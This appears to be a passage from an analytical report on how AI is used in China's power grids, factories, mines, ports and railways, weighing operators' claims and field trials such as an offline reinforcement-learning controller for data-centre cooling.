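The dispatching system described publicly in the most detail is Qihang, which belongs to State Grid's company in Jiaxing, Zhejiang. Typhoon Co-may came ashore in the province at about 4.30 am on 30 July 2025. China Daily reported that at 8.19 am the dispatcher Cai Yunjie dealt with a tripped line with the help of Qihang, which the company calls its "virtual chief dispatcher".

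When a protective device cuts off a power line, the dispatcher has to find the fault, isolate that stretch and, if possible, supply customers by another route. To do this, she needs fault data and the responses of the protective devices, and during a typhoon she may need them for several lines at once. Qihang gathers this information, raises alerts, generates "tickets" with one click, makes phone calls in a synthetic voice, and sends out work orders and follows them up.

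The tickets are probably the written switching sequences that grid staff follow. If so, somebody has to read each one carefully, since steps in the wrong order can put voltage on a line where a crew is working. The company describes Qihang as an aid to decisions, so its role in switching is advisory. But China Daily described the work orders as automated, which means a repair crew may set out on the AI's instructions without a dispatcher's approval.

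The company tried this arrangement in Pinghu, a smaller city administered by Jiaxing. Gong Liwu, another of its dispatchers, said it had cut the time spent retrieving information by 30 per cent and made the handling of critical operations over 40 per cent more efficient. China Daily did not publish a baseline in minutes, the dates of the trial, the number of faults or any record of wrong or rejected suggestions.

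Without a baseline, the 30 per cent cut in retrieval time could be important or trivial. If retrieval took ten minutes of a one-hour outage, customers would get their power back three minutes sooner. The 40 per cent figure is vaguer, because it could mean that each operation took 40 per cent less time, or that dispatchers completed 40 per cent more operations in an hour, which is about 29 per cent less time for each.

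State Grid Jiaxing is now extending Qihang to its other county-level subsidiaries. That seems reasonable for a tool that finds information, because a dispatcher who distrusts it can go back to the old method. The same evidence would be weak support for letting Qihang operate switches.

Other grid projects are moving closer to closed-loop control. China Southern's subsidiary in Shenzhen has tested automatic restoration at a working substation. The NDRC and the NEA want companies to explore using AI for "dispatch control" as well as for advice. State Grid Zhejiang's most ambitious pilot is an "intelligent driving" hub for the grid of a very large city. Xu and Zhang describe it as a system with its own hardware that covers perception, cognition, decision and control. Their description suggests closed-loop operation, but the company has not said which actions, if any, would still need a dispatcher's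 approval.

Lyu Tingyan of China Three Gorges Corporation, which runs the country's largest hydroelectric dam, warned that false data or an attack could have severe consequences as machines make more decisions, according to Xinhua's *China intensifies digital push in energy sector amid AI boom* (2026). Guo Jianbo of the Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed checking the AI's strategies on a digital twin, a simulation that tracks the state of the real grid. This would catch a plan that overloads a line, but would miss one based on a broken sensor if the twin takes its readings from the same sensor.

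### Virtual power plants

A grid dispatcher who is short of 30 megawatts can ask a power station for more or ask customers to use less. A virtual power plant makes the second option practical. Its operator signs up factories, office buildings, car chargers and batteries. When a request comes, its software identifies which of them can respond and sends them instructions.

The planners describe something close to closed-loop control, in which the operator's platform optimises the strategy and generates the control instructions. They say a related system for industrial parks adjusts air conditioning and charging power automatically. Automation makes sense because nobody could approve thousands of small changes individually. Each change is fairly harmless, but together they can cause trouble. For example, if the software restarts every charger at ten o'clock, it may create a new peak in demand.

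China had 592 virtual power plants in operation by June 2026, with a maximum adjustment capability of 20.4 gigawatts, according to ITHome's *国家能源局：截至 2026 年 6 月底全国已建成并投运虚拟电厂项目数量达 592 个，同比增长 78.9%* (2026). Capability had grown by 62.7 per cent in a year and passed the official 2027 goal of 20 gigawatts. The average project can shift about 35 megawatts. Adjustable demand provides 80 per cent of the resources, car charging 12 per cent and storage less than 4 per cent, so the typical virtual power plant consists mainly of customers who have agreed to change when they use electricity.

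An operator can qualify with ordinary software, so 592 is not a count of AI systems. ITHome also cites official data that virtual power plants totalled over 35 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but the NEA's growth figures imply a capability of only 16.9 gigawatts. The larger number probably includes all the equipment that operators have signed up, much of which they cannot turn down at any given moment.

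Capability is also a maximum, and the actual reduction in an event is hard to measure. A meter records what a factory used, but the reduction depends on what it would have used otherwise. If a factory that normally draws 10 megawatts falls to 7.5 when asked to cut back, the operator will report a reduction of 2.5 megawatts. But if the factory had already planned a short shift and would have drawn only 8 megawatts, the true reduction is 0.5 megawatts. Operators therefore need to publish how they estimate what a factory would have used, along with the reduction they claim.

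### Nuclear plants, oil and gas

Seetao's *Artificial intelligence energy field promotion will release multiple signals* (2026), an infrastructure trade press article, lists automatic start-up and shutdown of nuclear units among the 51 scenarios. To start a nuclear unit, operators start the nuclear reaction, heat the plant, bring the turbine up to speed and connect the generator to the grid, with checks along the way. The NDRC and the NEA refer to "one-button" start-up and shutdown of equipment, systems and whole units.

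Conventional control software can automate such a sequence without a trained model, and reactors have separate protection systems that shut them down when they cross a safety limit. The risk depends on whether AI chooses the steps or only monitors them, and on whether the protection system stays independent of the AI, but neither is clear from the scenario's name. Most of the planners' other nuclear uses, such as early warnings, tracing the causes of incidents and robots for high-radiation areas, are further from the controls.

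The AI that nuclear operators report using is more modest. China General Nuclear says its new Taipingling plant in Guangdong has more than 50 "digital employees", which extract data within seconds, are over 99 per cent accurate and save more than 1,500 working hours a year, according to World Journal's *粵港澳區華龍1號發電逾百億千瓦時 滿足百萬人口1年用電* (2026). The total saving is less than one full-time job, and the average is about 30 hours a year for each digital employee. The figure must be partly a projection, because the first unit entered service only in April 2026.

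The company also reports no unplanned shutdowns at the two reactors, which had then been in service for only about seven and four months. The digital employees handle data and paperwork, so they probably have little to do with this record.

In oil and gas, PetroChina's Kunlun model covers 152 uses, from exploration and refining to finance. It processes 48.5 billion tokens (fragments of text or other data) a day, the Emirates News Agency reported. That is heavy use, but a token counts the same whether it is spent on a financial summary or a refinery's temperature settings, so the total doesn't measure how often the model affects physical equipment.

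Planners want closed-loop control of pipelines, with "black screen" regulation, an industry term for automation that needs little or no human input under normal conditions. Staff may then have to take over only in emergencies, with little recent practice. Airlines use simulator training to address a similar problem with autopilots, and pipeline companies could do the same.

### The utilities' large models

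State Grid's Guangming and China Southern's Da Watt (大瓦特) are each closer to a family of tools than a single product. State Grid already uses Guangming to draft connection plans for customers, and its Zhejiang company is building the high-voltage inspection agents on it. Da Watt searches technical knowledge, detects defects and supports dispatch, grid planning and safety supervision. China Southern has also built a base model that handles several kinds of data and that applications across the company can use.

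Sharing a base model saves each team from training its own, but it also creates a route to common-cause failure. If an update makes the base model worse at reading a certain kind of image, every application that depends on it may get worse on the same day. The companies could reduce this risk by updating one province at a time. Seetao also reports that Alibaba Cloud has partnerships with 80 per cent of the central state energy companies. Many of these may involve nothing more critical than office software, but it would be useful to know which ones involve systems used in control rooms.

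Hu Senlin of the oil company CNOOC told Xinhua in July 2026 that the industry was short of specialised large models and good data, two months after the NEA had counted dozens of such models. Both claims can be true if many of the models are narrow or duplicate each other. Trivium China had earlier warned that such a broad plan could fragment research and leave "many half-baked solutions". It thought a broad approach could work for commercial products, where the market can pick winners, but called it risky for research that will reshape critical national infrastructure. The NEA apparently shares some of this worry, since it promised in its call for pilots to promote projects that avoid redundant investment.

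### Missing failures and comparison groups

Operators' reports are good evidence that a system exists and of the task its owner has given it, but much weaker evidence that it works better than what came before. Companies choose which cases to publicise, and the Jiaxing dispatchers, the Taipingling plant and PetroChina all reported successes. None of these accounts mentions a missed fault, a bad suggestion or a system that staff switched off, though any large deployment will have had some of each.

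The pilot programme may not correct this. According to Hu, companies must summarise their innovations, help others to copy them, finish on time and report progress to the body that recommended them, which is either the provincial energy authority or the head office of the company's own group. Disappointing reports will therefore often go first to someone who backed the project. Applicants also needed a record free of quality and safety problems. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the pilots will run at better-managed sites than the ones that later copy them.

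State Grid Jiaxing could easily set up a comparison group because it is introducing Qihang one county at a time. It could compare counties that already have the assistant with those that don't yet, over the same months and storms. If the average outage fell from 60 minutes to 45 in the counties with Qihang and from 60 to 50 in the others, only about five of the 15 minutes saved would be attributable to the assistant. The company could also publish how often dispatchers rejected Qihang's suggestions and how often they were right to do so.

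## Factories, mines, ports and railways: what operators report

Manufacturers publish more figures about AI than grid companies do, partly because MIIT grades their plants and asks for results. MIIT's grading criteria, *智能工厂梯度培育要素条件* (2025), come with a list of 40 standard factory tasks to which a company can apply new technology. Ten are in production itself and 12 are in production management. The rest range from product design to marketing, so a company can use AI for many of these tasks without using it on production machinery.

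### What AI does in a factory

In visual inspection, a camera or an X-ray machine takes a picture of each part, and a trained model scores how likely the part is to be defective. At CITIC Dicastal, a car parts maker in Hebei, an AI X-ray system does 90 per cent of the inspection work that people used to do by eye, according to the World Economic Forum's *Inside China's Industrial Transformation* (2026). That figure measures how much labour the system replaces, not how many defects it catches.

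The number of cracked castings an inspection system misses depends partly on the score above which managers choose to reject a part. Suppose 50 of 10,000 castings have a hidden crack. If the factory rejects every casting that scores above 0.3, it might catch 49 of the cracked ones and scrap 400 good ones. With a cutoff of 0.7, it might scrap only 30 good castings but ship ten cracked ones. A wheel maker should prefer the lower cutoff, because a scrapped wheel can be melted down and recast, while a cracked one may break on a motorway. If a mechanical arm removes rejected parts at once, the inspection is closed-loop, even though a manager made the most important decision by setting the cutoff.

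Predictive maintenance aims to repair a machine shortly before it breaks. A worn bearing vibrates differently from a new one, so a model trained on vibration or sound recordings can warn engineers in advance. The engineers decide when to stop the machine, so this use is mostly advisory. Xinjiang Kunlun Zinc, a smelting company, uses predictive maintenance and has cut downtime by 15 to 20 per cent, but the World Economic Forum credits that improvement to better blending of raw materials and better process control. The figure therefore doesn't show what the maintenance model contributed.

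Process optimisation means choosing settings that affect one another, such as a furnace's temperature, feed rate and air flow. The AI estimates the best combination from past data, and an ordinary controller keeps the furnace at those settings. An operator may approve each new setting, or the software may send it straight to the controller. Kunlun Zinc cut its energy use by 10 to 15 per cent through blending and control. MIIT also lists real-time closed-loop control as a task. But one technique it names, model predictive control, has been common in oil refineries for decades and doesn't need a trained neural network.

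Scheduling software decides which order goes to which machine and when. A tyre plant in Gui'an, in south-west China, used AI to forecast demand and coordinate production with sales. The World Economic Forum reported that the time needed to draw up a weekly schedule fell from 24 hours to one, and that on-time delivery improved by 12 per cent. Faster scheduling is useful mainly when something goes wrong, such as a mixing machine breaking down, because planners can draw up a new schedule the same morning. A bad schedule usually delays orders rather than causing injuries.

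Mobile robots carry parts between the warehouse and the production line. Older automated guided vehicles follow a fixed route, such as a magnetic strip, and stop if something blocks it. Autonomous mobile robots use sensors to locate themselves and can plan a way round the obstacle. A central program typically assigns the trips without human approval, so this is closed-loop control, although the machines are slow and the building is mapped. A fault in that program could stop the whole fleet and, soon afterwards, the production line.

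Large factories combine these uses. Chint, which makes low-voltage electrical equipment near Wenzhou, has developed 36 AI agents for scheduling, quality decisions, maintenance and energy saving, according to Wenzhou Daily's *正泰上榜全国卓越级智能工厂名单，为温州唯一！* (2026). The newspaper did not explain what the agents can do without human approval. An agent for quality decisions might reject a part itself or only write a note for an inspector.

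### Four tiers of smart factory

Most of China's smart factories are in a tier that does not require AI. *253个工厂拟入选卓越级智能工厂项目名单* (Zhou, 2026) gave counts for all four tiers in mid-2026. *我国拟新增34家领航级智能工厂* (Xinhua, 2026) updated the count for the advanced tier, and *China unveils 34 new flagship enterprises to accelerate AI-driven transformation* (Global Times) reported the latest number of flagship factories.

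| Tier | Latest count | Minimum share of tasks using AI (2025 criteria) | Who grades the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Over 56,000 (June 2026) | None | The company itself |
| Advanced | Over 13,000 (September 2026) | None | Provinces and central state companies |
| Excellence | Over 500 (September 2026), with 253 more proposed in October | 20 per cent | MIIT and other national bodies |
| Flagship | 49 (November 2026) | 60 per cent | MIIT and other national bodies |

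Ordinary digital equipment is enough for the basic tier. Chongqing's local rules, *2026年重庆市基础级智能工厂（数字化车间）和先进级智能工厂条件* (2026), set six conditions for this tier, and none mentions AI. For example, at least 60 per cent of a plant's production equipment must be digitally controlled, and its workshop software must cover at least four of six listed functions, such as scheduling and energy management. For the advanced tier, MIIT asks for "intelligent" applications in key tasks but sets no minimum for AI. The ministry's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, said in October that it would encourage factories in both tiers to apply AI, according to China Daily's *Policy to spur next-gen smart plants* (2026).

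Companies assess themselves for the basic tier under MIIT's *关于开展2025年度智能工厂梯度培育行动的通知* (2025). In Jiangsu, an online system suggests a tier based on the company's own answers, according to the province's self-assessment guide, *江苏省智能工厂梯度建设典型场景企业自评价参考* (2026). The basic-tier count can therefore rise as quickly as companies submit self-assessments. National Business Daily reported on 7 June that MIIT's total for this tier was 35,000, and Zhou's figure for the end of that month was 56,000. Companies can't have finished 21,000 smart factories in three weeks, so the ministry had probably added a large batch of earlier self-assessments.

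The tiers may also overlap. A factory must rate itself as basic before it can become advanced, and must pass through both middle tiers to become a flagship. If officials keep counting a factory in the lower tiers after it moves up, the 56,000 basic factories already include all the others. That would explain why Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC in November gave 56,000 as the total for all smart factories. Adding the tiers could then count one plant up to four times. Tong's *China Has Over 43,000 Smart Factories, Report Says* reports an earlier CAICT total that seems to add them in this way.

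Factories in the higher tiers face stricter checks. Companies vouch for the accuracy of their applications, but experts review them and officials make spot checks on site, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026). Applicants for the flagship tier must also answer the experts' questions. These checks make a flagship factory's AI share more credible than a basic factory's self-rating.

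The 34 factories that joined the flagship tier in November use AI in over 70 per cent of their tasks and have more than 1,000 industrial agents, according to Exame's *IA já está em mais de 70% das fábricas inteligentes líderes* (2026). Like the national adoption rates, this share does not separate office work from the control of machines.

Global Times reported that labour productivity in the same factories had risen by an average of 34.4 per cent. For the programme as a whole, MIIT claimed that defect rates had fallen by 47 per cent and development times by 38 per cent, according to National Business Daily. The 47 per cent figure is relative, so it could mean a fall from 2 defective parts in 100 to about 1, or from 2 in 10,000 to about 1. These factories also bought new machines and reorganised their work, so AI accounts for only part of the reported gains.

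MIIT's 21 performance indicators for smart factories include sales growth, energy use and the number of AI models, but none covers injuries, AI errors or how often staff override a system. The criteria exclude companies that have had a "relatively serious" or worse accident in the past three years. Under China's accident classification, such an accident involves at least three deaths, ten serious injuries or 10 million yuan in direct losses, so a company with one recent death could still qualify. An indicator for how often staff override or switch off an AI system would be easy to add, and other factories would learn far more about the system's reliability from it than from the number of models.

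### How dark is a "dark factory"?

A "dark factory" could run with the lights off because nobody inside needs to see. Xinhua's *Yearender* (2025) applied the label to GAC Aion's car plant in Guangzhou, where robotic arms work almost continuously and produce a car roughly every 53 seconds. Xinhua did not say how many people work there, so readers can't tell from its report whether the plant fits the definition.

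The speed of a car plant's line doesn't show how much of the work robots do. A car may pass through several hundred workstations, and if each takes 53 seconds, a finished car leaves every 53 seconds whether the stations are staffed or automated. Conventional car plants with thousands of workers run at about the same pace. In a modern plant, robots usually do most of the welding and painting, while people fit the wiring, seats and trim, because soft and flexible parts are hard for robots to handle. A plant can therefore run its welding shop without lights and still need them for the people in its assembly hall.

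Xinhua also did not identify any decision that AI makes at GAC Aion, where the robot arms may just repeat fixed programmes. It was more specific about the Maextro plant in Hefei, which the carmaker JAC built with Huawei. Robots there paint car bodies in two colours at once, and the plant manager said that achieving the necessary precision took six months of training and refining AI models. This appears to be closed-loop control of only one narrow task.

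Xinhua's other example of a dark factory, the tyre maker Yongsheng Rubber in Shandong, has over 95 per cent of its core equipment under numerical control. This means that a computer directs the machines, which does not require AI or imply that the factory has no workers.

Chinese specialists are more cautious about the idea. CAICT's *工业智能创新发展报告* (2026) describes factories that need almost no human intervention as a future prospect. Wei Hongxu of the Anbound think tank told Xinhua that smart manufacturing "remains short of full commercial maturity". GAC could easily answer the question for its own plant by publishing how many people work each shift, including maintenance contractors, and which decisions software makes without them.

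### Humanoid robots at work

Figures for humanoid robots mostly count production. According to *AI emerges as new growth engine for China's industries* (Qi, 2026), Gan Xiaobin of MIIT expected China's output to exceed 100,000 in 2026. On 28 June the robot maker AGIBOT completed its 15,000th robot and delivered it straight to a Shanghai factory for regular use on a production line. Qi described it as an "embodied AI" robot, a broader category than humanoids, and did not report where the other 14,999 went.

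Humanoids can also go to laboratories, showrooms and training centres, where people guide them through movements to collect data. Global Times illustrated its report on flagship factories with a photograph of dozens of UBTECH humanoids at a smart factory in Ningbo in March 2025. According to the caption, they were carrying out training tasks, so it would be premature to count them as factory workers.

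Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) reported that robots had entered service in manufacturing, emergency rescue and catering, but gave no figures for any of these uses. Zhang (2026), in *从“会表演”到“能干活”，2026世界智能制造大会南京开幕*, noted that robots at trade fairs used to turn somersaults and make coffee, while those at a November fair in Nanjing moved materials and inspected products. The newer demonstrations are closer to factory work, but exhibitors still choose the task, lighting and timing.

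A useful count would include only robots that do a production task on ordinary shifts, and would give their speed and how often they need help. Suppose a person moves a box every 10 seconds and a humanoid moves one every 20, but the humanoid stops for six minutes an hour while somebody helps it. It moves 162 boxes an hour, compared with the person's 360. But if it works 20 hours a day and the person works eight, it moves 3,240 boxes a day, compared with the person's 2,880. A slow robot can therefore be worth buying, provided the person who helps it can look after several others too. Conventional industrial robots remain far more common than humanoids. Chinese users installed 354,000 of them in 2025.

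### Driverless trucks and remote coal faces

An open-pit mine is an easier place to drive than a city because the company controls who enters and the trucks repeat the same slow trip between an excavator and a dump. A driverless truck typically finds its position by satellite, follows a digital map and uses laser scanners, radar and cameras to detect obstacles. A dispatch program chooses its next destination. The excavator operator, who is usually still a person, shows the truck where to stop, loads it and releases it. Control room staff watch the fleet and can take over if a truck gets stuck behind a fallen rock.

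For driverless mining trucks, the roads are harder to manage than the traffic. The pit changes shape as the mine digs, so a map can be out of date within a day, and dust can block a laser scanner's view. People also drive bulldozers, water carts and pickups on these roads, and mines often fit these vehicles with positioning devices so that the driverless trucks can avoid them. If a truck loses its connection, the usual minimal-risk response is to stop, which is safe on a flat road but less safe on an icy slope with a loaded truck behind. If a server fault stops the whole fleet, the main consequence is lost production.

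EACON, a Chinese supplier of driverless mining systems, told Qi that its technology was running more than 3,100 trucks a day in over 40 mines. That average of up to 78 trucks per mine suggests that many customers are well beyond small trials. The company did not say how many trucks still carry a safety driver or how often remote staff intervene. Mine operators would also want to know how many tonnes each truck moves in a month, counting the time it spends waiting for help.

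In May 2025, the state-owned power company Huaneng put 100 battery-powered driverless trucks into service at Yimin, its open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia. The trucks have no cab, so they can't carry a safety driver, which makes them stronger evidence of driverless operation than a count of trucks with the software installed. People still maintain the trucks and supervise them from a control room.

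In an automated underground longwall coal mine, a cutting machine called a shearer moves back and forth along a wall of coal that may be 200 metres or more long. A conveyor carries the coal away, and a row of hydraulic supports holds up the roof, moving forward one after another as the shearer passes. An operator first guides the shearer along the wall, and it then repeats the same cut automatically. Operators watch video from a control room away from the coal face, which may be on the surface, and correct the cut when the seam rises or dips.

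A machine that repeats a stored path is using ordinary automation. It uses AI when a model analyses camera images or other sensor data to tell coal from rock, spot a large lump that could jam the conveyor, or detect a person in a danger zone. Counts of "intelligent" coal faces, the term Chinese officials use, do not separate AI from ordinary automation, and counts of smart factories have the same weakness. Even with remote operation, some crews still have to work underground to repair machines, move cables and deal with bad roof conditions.

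The NDRC's priorities for AI Plus projects include mining operations, work at height and disaster response, Xinhua reported. In all three, machines can replace people in dangerous places. Safety is a better reason to automate than speed, so mine operators should judge a remotely operated coal face by how many hours people still spend near the shearer as well as by how much coal it produces.

### From ship to stack

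Automated container terminals combine several kinds of control. In China, large ones opened at Qingdao and at Shanghai's Yangshan port in 2017 and at Tianjin in 2021. Designs differ, but a container that arrives by sea typically goes through the following steps:

1. **Planning.** Before the ship docks, scheduling software decides the order of unloading and gives each container a place in the yard. Planners review the result and change it if the ship is late or a crane breaks down.
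2. **Unloading.** A crane on the quay lifts the container. Much of the movement is automatic, but an operator in an office often guides the crane over the ship by video, because the ship rises, falls and sways.
3. **Identification.** Cameras read the container's number and photograph any damage. This is a standard use of image recognition, and staff deal with numbers that the software can't read.
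4. **Unlocking.** Workers or robots remove the metal locks that held the container to its neighbours at sea. Where people do this, the terminal has to keep the driverless carriers away from them.
5. **Transport.** Fleet software sends a driverless carrier to the crane, plans its route and prevents collisions. Nobody approves individual trips.
6. **Stacking.** An automatic yard crane puts the container in its place. When a lorry later comes to collect it, a remote operator may help with the last few metres, because the lorry's driver is close by.

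Many of the carriers need little AI. Those at Qingdao and Yangshan navigate using markers in the ground, which works well because the terminals were built for them. The driverless vehicles at Tianjin's newer terminal rely on satellite positioning and their own sensors. Such vehicles are easier to introduce at an older port because the operator doesn't have to dig up the ground, but they depend more on software to recognise obstacles correctly.

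The scheduling software probably affects the port's output more than the vehicles do. If the software sends three carriers to one crane and none to the next, the second crane stands idle however well the carriers drive. Much of this software uses mathematical optimisation, which searches for the best plan under fixed rules and doesn't need a trained model. A terminal can therefore be highly automated while using little AI. Anyone counting "automated terminals" needs to state whether the whole journey is automated or only the yard cranes.

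### Inspecting high-speed railways

Railway companies use AI mainly to find defects. On a high-speed line, fastenings hold each rail down roughly every 0.6 metres, so an inspection train travelling at 300 kilometres an hour passes about 140 a second on each rail. Cameras can photograph them all, but no person could look at the pictures at that speed. A trained model picks out the pictures in which a fastening seems broken or missing, and staff check these before sending a crew.

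Trackside cameras photograph the underside of passing trains, and software flags loose or missing parts. Inspection trains measure the shape of the track and the position of the overhead wire. Engineers can use repeated measurements to estimate when a section will drift out of tolerance, and repair it during the nightly closure. If the rails at one spot are 2 millimetres out of line, the limit is 5 millimetres and the error grows by half a millimetre a month, they have about six months to fix it. A straight-line estimate like this doesn't need AI, but a trained model may do better where weather, traffic and the ground all affect the rate.

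This use is advisory, though, as with power lines, staff may never look at the pictures the model does not flag. Railways have a second check, because the inspection train returns and measurements of the track's shape may reveal a fault the cameras missed.

Train control on China's high-speed lines is separate from AI inspection. Signalling equipment calculates how far and how fast each train may go, and brakes it automatically if the driver exceeds the permitted speed. The equipment follows fixed rules that engineers can check in advance, not the output of a trained model. Trains on the Beijing–Zhangjiakou line can also drive themselves at up to 350 kilometres an hour, with a driver on board to supervise. They follow a calculated speed curve, and the signalling equipment can still stop them. An AI inspection system can affect train control indirectly, for example if it finds a defect and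 staff decide to lower a speed limit.

### Comparing the sectors

The table compares the main uses. "State media" includes reports in which a journalist passes on a company's own figures.

| Sector | Task | Degree of autonomy | Documented scale | Source type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | Visual inspection | Closed-loop if a machine removes the part | 90 per cent of former manual checks at CITIC Dicastal | Award scheme and company |
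| Factories | Maintenance and scheduling | Mostly advisory | Single plants, such as Kunlun Zinc and the Gui'an tyre plant | Company and industrial park |
| Factories | Humanoid robots | Unclear | 15,000 robots made by AGIBOT, with an unknown share in production | Company, through state media |
| Open-pit mines | Driverless haulage | Closed-loop with remote supervision | Over 3,100 trucks in over 40 mines (EACON) | Supplier, through state media |
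| Underground mines | Remote coal cutting | Automatic repetition with remote operators | Varies by mine | Operators |
| Ports | Moving and stacking containers | Closed-loop, with people handling exceptions | Terminals at Qingdao, Shanghai and Tianjin, among others | Operators |
| Railways | Finding defects | Advisory | High-speed lines | Operators |

Closed-loop control is most common where the operator can keep the public out, as in a mine, a port or a fenced part of a factory. The type of AI seems to matter less. Image recognition, for example, is advisory on a railway, where a false alarm could delay thousands of passengers, but closed-loop on a production line, where a false alarm wastes one casting.

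Almost all the detailed cases come from companies with something to sell or from programmes set up to find good examples. Zhang reported that the flagship factories come from several hundred thousand industrial firms. Even if there are only 200,000 such firms, the 49 flagships represent fewer than one in 4,000. Five of the 12 companies in the World Economic Forum's paper belong to the Forum's own Global Lighthouse Network, which recognises advanced factories, and the Forum's partner on the paper was a research institute of China Southern Power Grid. The paper gives China's robot density as 470 per 10,000 workers, a figure the International Federation of Robotics has replaced with much lower ones. This suggests the Forum did not check every claim closely.

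Choosing the best cases can produce an impressive average even when a technology does nothing. Suppose 100 factories install the same scheduling software. Changes in orders then raise output by 20 per cent in ten of them and lower it by 20 per cent in another ten, while output in the other 80 stays the same. The average change is zero, but an award scheme that picks the ten best factories will accurately report a gain of 20 per cent. AI scheduling probably has some benefit, but the winners' results don't show how much.

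The same cases appear in several sources, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. CITIC Dicastal is in the Global Lighthouse Network and is one of the 34 new flagship factories on the official list that ITHome published. The World Economic Forum drew on a CAICT collection of cases for its corporate examples. The Brazilian magazine Exame credits its report on the flagship factories to Xinhua's website.

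## Field trials and statistical studies: do the systems work, and do they make work safer

Operators' reports rarely show what would have happened without the AI. Published trials are more useful because researchers have to say what they compared, for how long and under what conditions. Several teams have tested AI controllers on working Chinese equipment or on Chinese operating data, measuring energy use, boiler efficiency or voltage. Determining whether automation reduces injuries requires accident records from many workplaces.

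### Cooling a data centre

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a learned controller in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China during 2024. The rooms held the servers of a big video-sharing website, so overheating could have affected its users. Each room had 10 or 11 cooling units, which use a fan to blow air past pipes of cold water. The controller was closed-loop, meaning that it set each unit's fan speed and water valve opening every five minutes without human approval.

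The baseline was the data centre's existing PID control, a standard industrial method. A PID controller responds to the gap between the measured and target temperature, how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. Each cooling unit had its own controller, which operated independently of the neighbouring units.

Coordinating the units can save energy because a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed. If one fan runs at full speed and another at 60 per cent, together they use 1.216 times the power of a single fan at full speed (1³ + 0.6³). If both run at 80 per cent, they move roughly the same amount of air with 1.024 times the power of a single fan at full speed (2 × 0.8³), a saving of about 16 per cent. In the trial, the AI generally ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves slightly further.

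The researchers reported that the cooling units inside the server rooms used 14 to 21 per cent less energy. In the first room, the units used 4.32 kilowatt-hours for every 100 used by the servers on one of the baseline days, and 3.40 in the AI's best run, a saving of about 1 per cent of the servers' own consumption. The paper says that cooling takes 30 to 40 per cent of a typical data centre's energy, but applying the 21 per cent to that share would greatly overstate the saving, because much of the energy for cooling goes to equipment outside the room, such as chillers, which the AI did not control.

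The AI could have made the chillers work harder by drawing more cold water. The team found no noticeable change in water pump speed or the temperature of the incoming water, so this probably didn't happen on any large scale. Confirming that would require figures for the chillers' electricity use.

The 21 per cent figure also depends on a weak comparison, between 24 hours in November and seven and a half hours in May. The team's longest comparison is better, with the AI controlling four units in the second room for two weeks from 17 June and the PID controllers running the same units for the next two weeks. The AI used less cooling energy at every level of server load. Switching between the two methods on randomly chosen days would have been better still, because it would have spread any difference in weather or equipment across both. The saving is probably real, since it appeared in both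 rooms and in several periods, but its exact size is less certain. The company Global Data Solutions helped fund the work, and some of its staff were co-authors.

Over more than 2,000 hours, the air supplied to the servers never exceeded the 25°C limit. This is encouraging, but if breaches happen independently and at a constant rate, the record is still compatible with about one breach every 670 hours, or 13 a year. (Dividing three by the number of hours gives the highest rate that the data can't exclude with 95 per cent confidence.) A server room can tolerate a few minutes of warm air, but a power grid operator would need a much longer record before trusting a controller to the same degree.

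### Learning from old records

Grid Mind's developers used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, in their grid simulator. Data centres can't allow trial and error on working servers, and the data-centre researchers considered an accurate simulator too hard to build. So they used offline reinforcement learning, in which the software learns only from records of what the old controllers did.

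Each record contains a state (such as temperatures and server load), an action (the fan speeds and valve openings) and the state that followed. The team calculated a reward for each record, with deductions for fan power, open valves and air that was too warm. They had about 180,000 records over 20 months for the first room and 140,000 over 15 months for the second.

From these records the software learns a function called Q, which estimates the total future reward for taking a given action in a given state. It also learns a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state. Simply picking the action with the highest Q can go badly wrong when the records don't cover every action. Suppose the old controllers always kept the fans between 70 and 90 per cent of full speed. The neural network still produces an estimate for 30 per cent, which may be far too high, and a policy that picks the highest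 estimate will tend to pick such errors. With ordinary trial and error, the software would try 30 per cent, the room would overheat, and the software would lower its estimate. Offline, it learns only from the existing records, so the error isn't corrected.

The researchers dealt with this by training the policy π to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the log:

**λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − L(s, π(s))**

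Here s is the state, a is the action in the log, π(s) is the policy's own choice, and λ sets the weight of the expected reward. In words, the policy should choose actions that promise a high reward, stay close to what the old controllers did in the same state, and avoid actions for which the software's model of the room is inconsistent. (In the published version, Q and L use a compressed encoding of the state and action.)

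The L term relies on the basic laws of physics staying the same if time runs backwards. The model predicts how the room will change over the next step and separately predicts the reverse change. The two predictions should cancel out. If they don't, the model is probably facing unfamiliar conditions, and L lowers the action's score.

The second term discourages unfamiliar actions without forbidding them. Suppose the log contains a fan speed of 0.80, and the expected reward λQ is 1.00 for a speed of 0.75 and 1.15 for a speed of 0.30. On reward alone, the policy would choose 0.30. The second term subtracts the squared distance from the logged action, which is 0.0025 for the first option and 0.25 for the second. Their scores become 0.9975 and 0.90, so the policy chooses 0.75. But if the network had overrated the slow speed even more, at 1.30, that option would score 1.05 and the policy would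 choose it.

Similarly, the formula reduces the reward when the air is too warm, but it does not prevent the temperature from exceeding the limit. The trial's safety therefore also depended on precautions outside the learning method.

The most important of these came from the data centre's operator, who at first let the AI control only four units in each room and kept the others under PID control. Once the results looked good, the AI controlled six units and later all of them. Before connecting a policy, the team tested it on historical data and inspected its proposed actions without carrying them out.

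During live operation, the software filtered out faulty sensor readings and averaged the policy's last five outputs to produce each command. If the policy's output for a fan jumped from 40 to 80 per cent and stayed there, the fan's speed would rise by 8 percentage points every five minutes and reach 80 per cent after 20 minutes. Averaging reduces the effect of a single extreme output but slows the response to a real emergency.

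The team tested rival AI methods only on a small rig with 22 servers, because they could not be sure those methods were safe enough for the real rooms. On the rig, two of the rivals saved energy by letting the air get too warm. The new controller stayed within a stricter limit of 22°C, although each of these tests lasted only six hours.

### Coal boilers and the Jiangsu grid

An earlier system with the same lead researcher advised operators at four coal-fired power stations. Zhan, Xu and colleagues trained the system, described in *DeepThermal* (2021), on one to two years of records from the plants' boilers. It recommends settings for dozens of controls, such as the valves that feed air into the furnace. A screen shows each recommendation with the current setting and marks large differences in red, and the operator makes the change.

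DeepThermal also learns from old records, but it first builds a simulator from them and trains the policy in it. The researchers didn't fully trust the simulator, so they discarded its predictions wherever a small change to the inputs changed the output a lot, and they reduced the reward for actions that were rare in the records.

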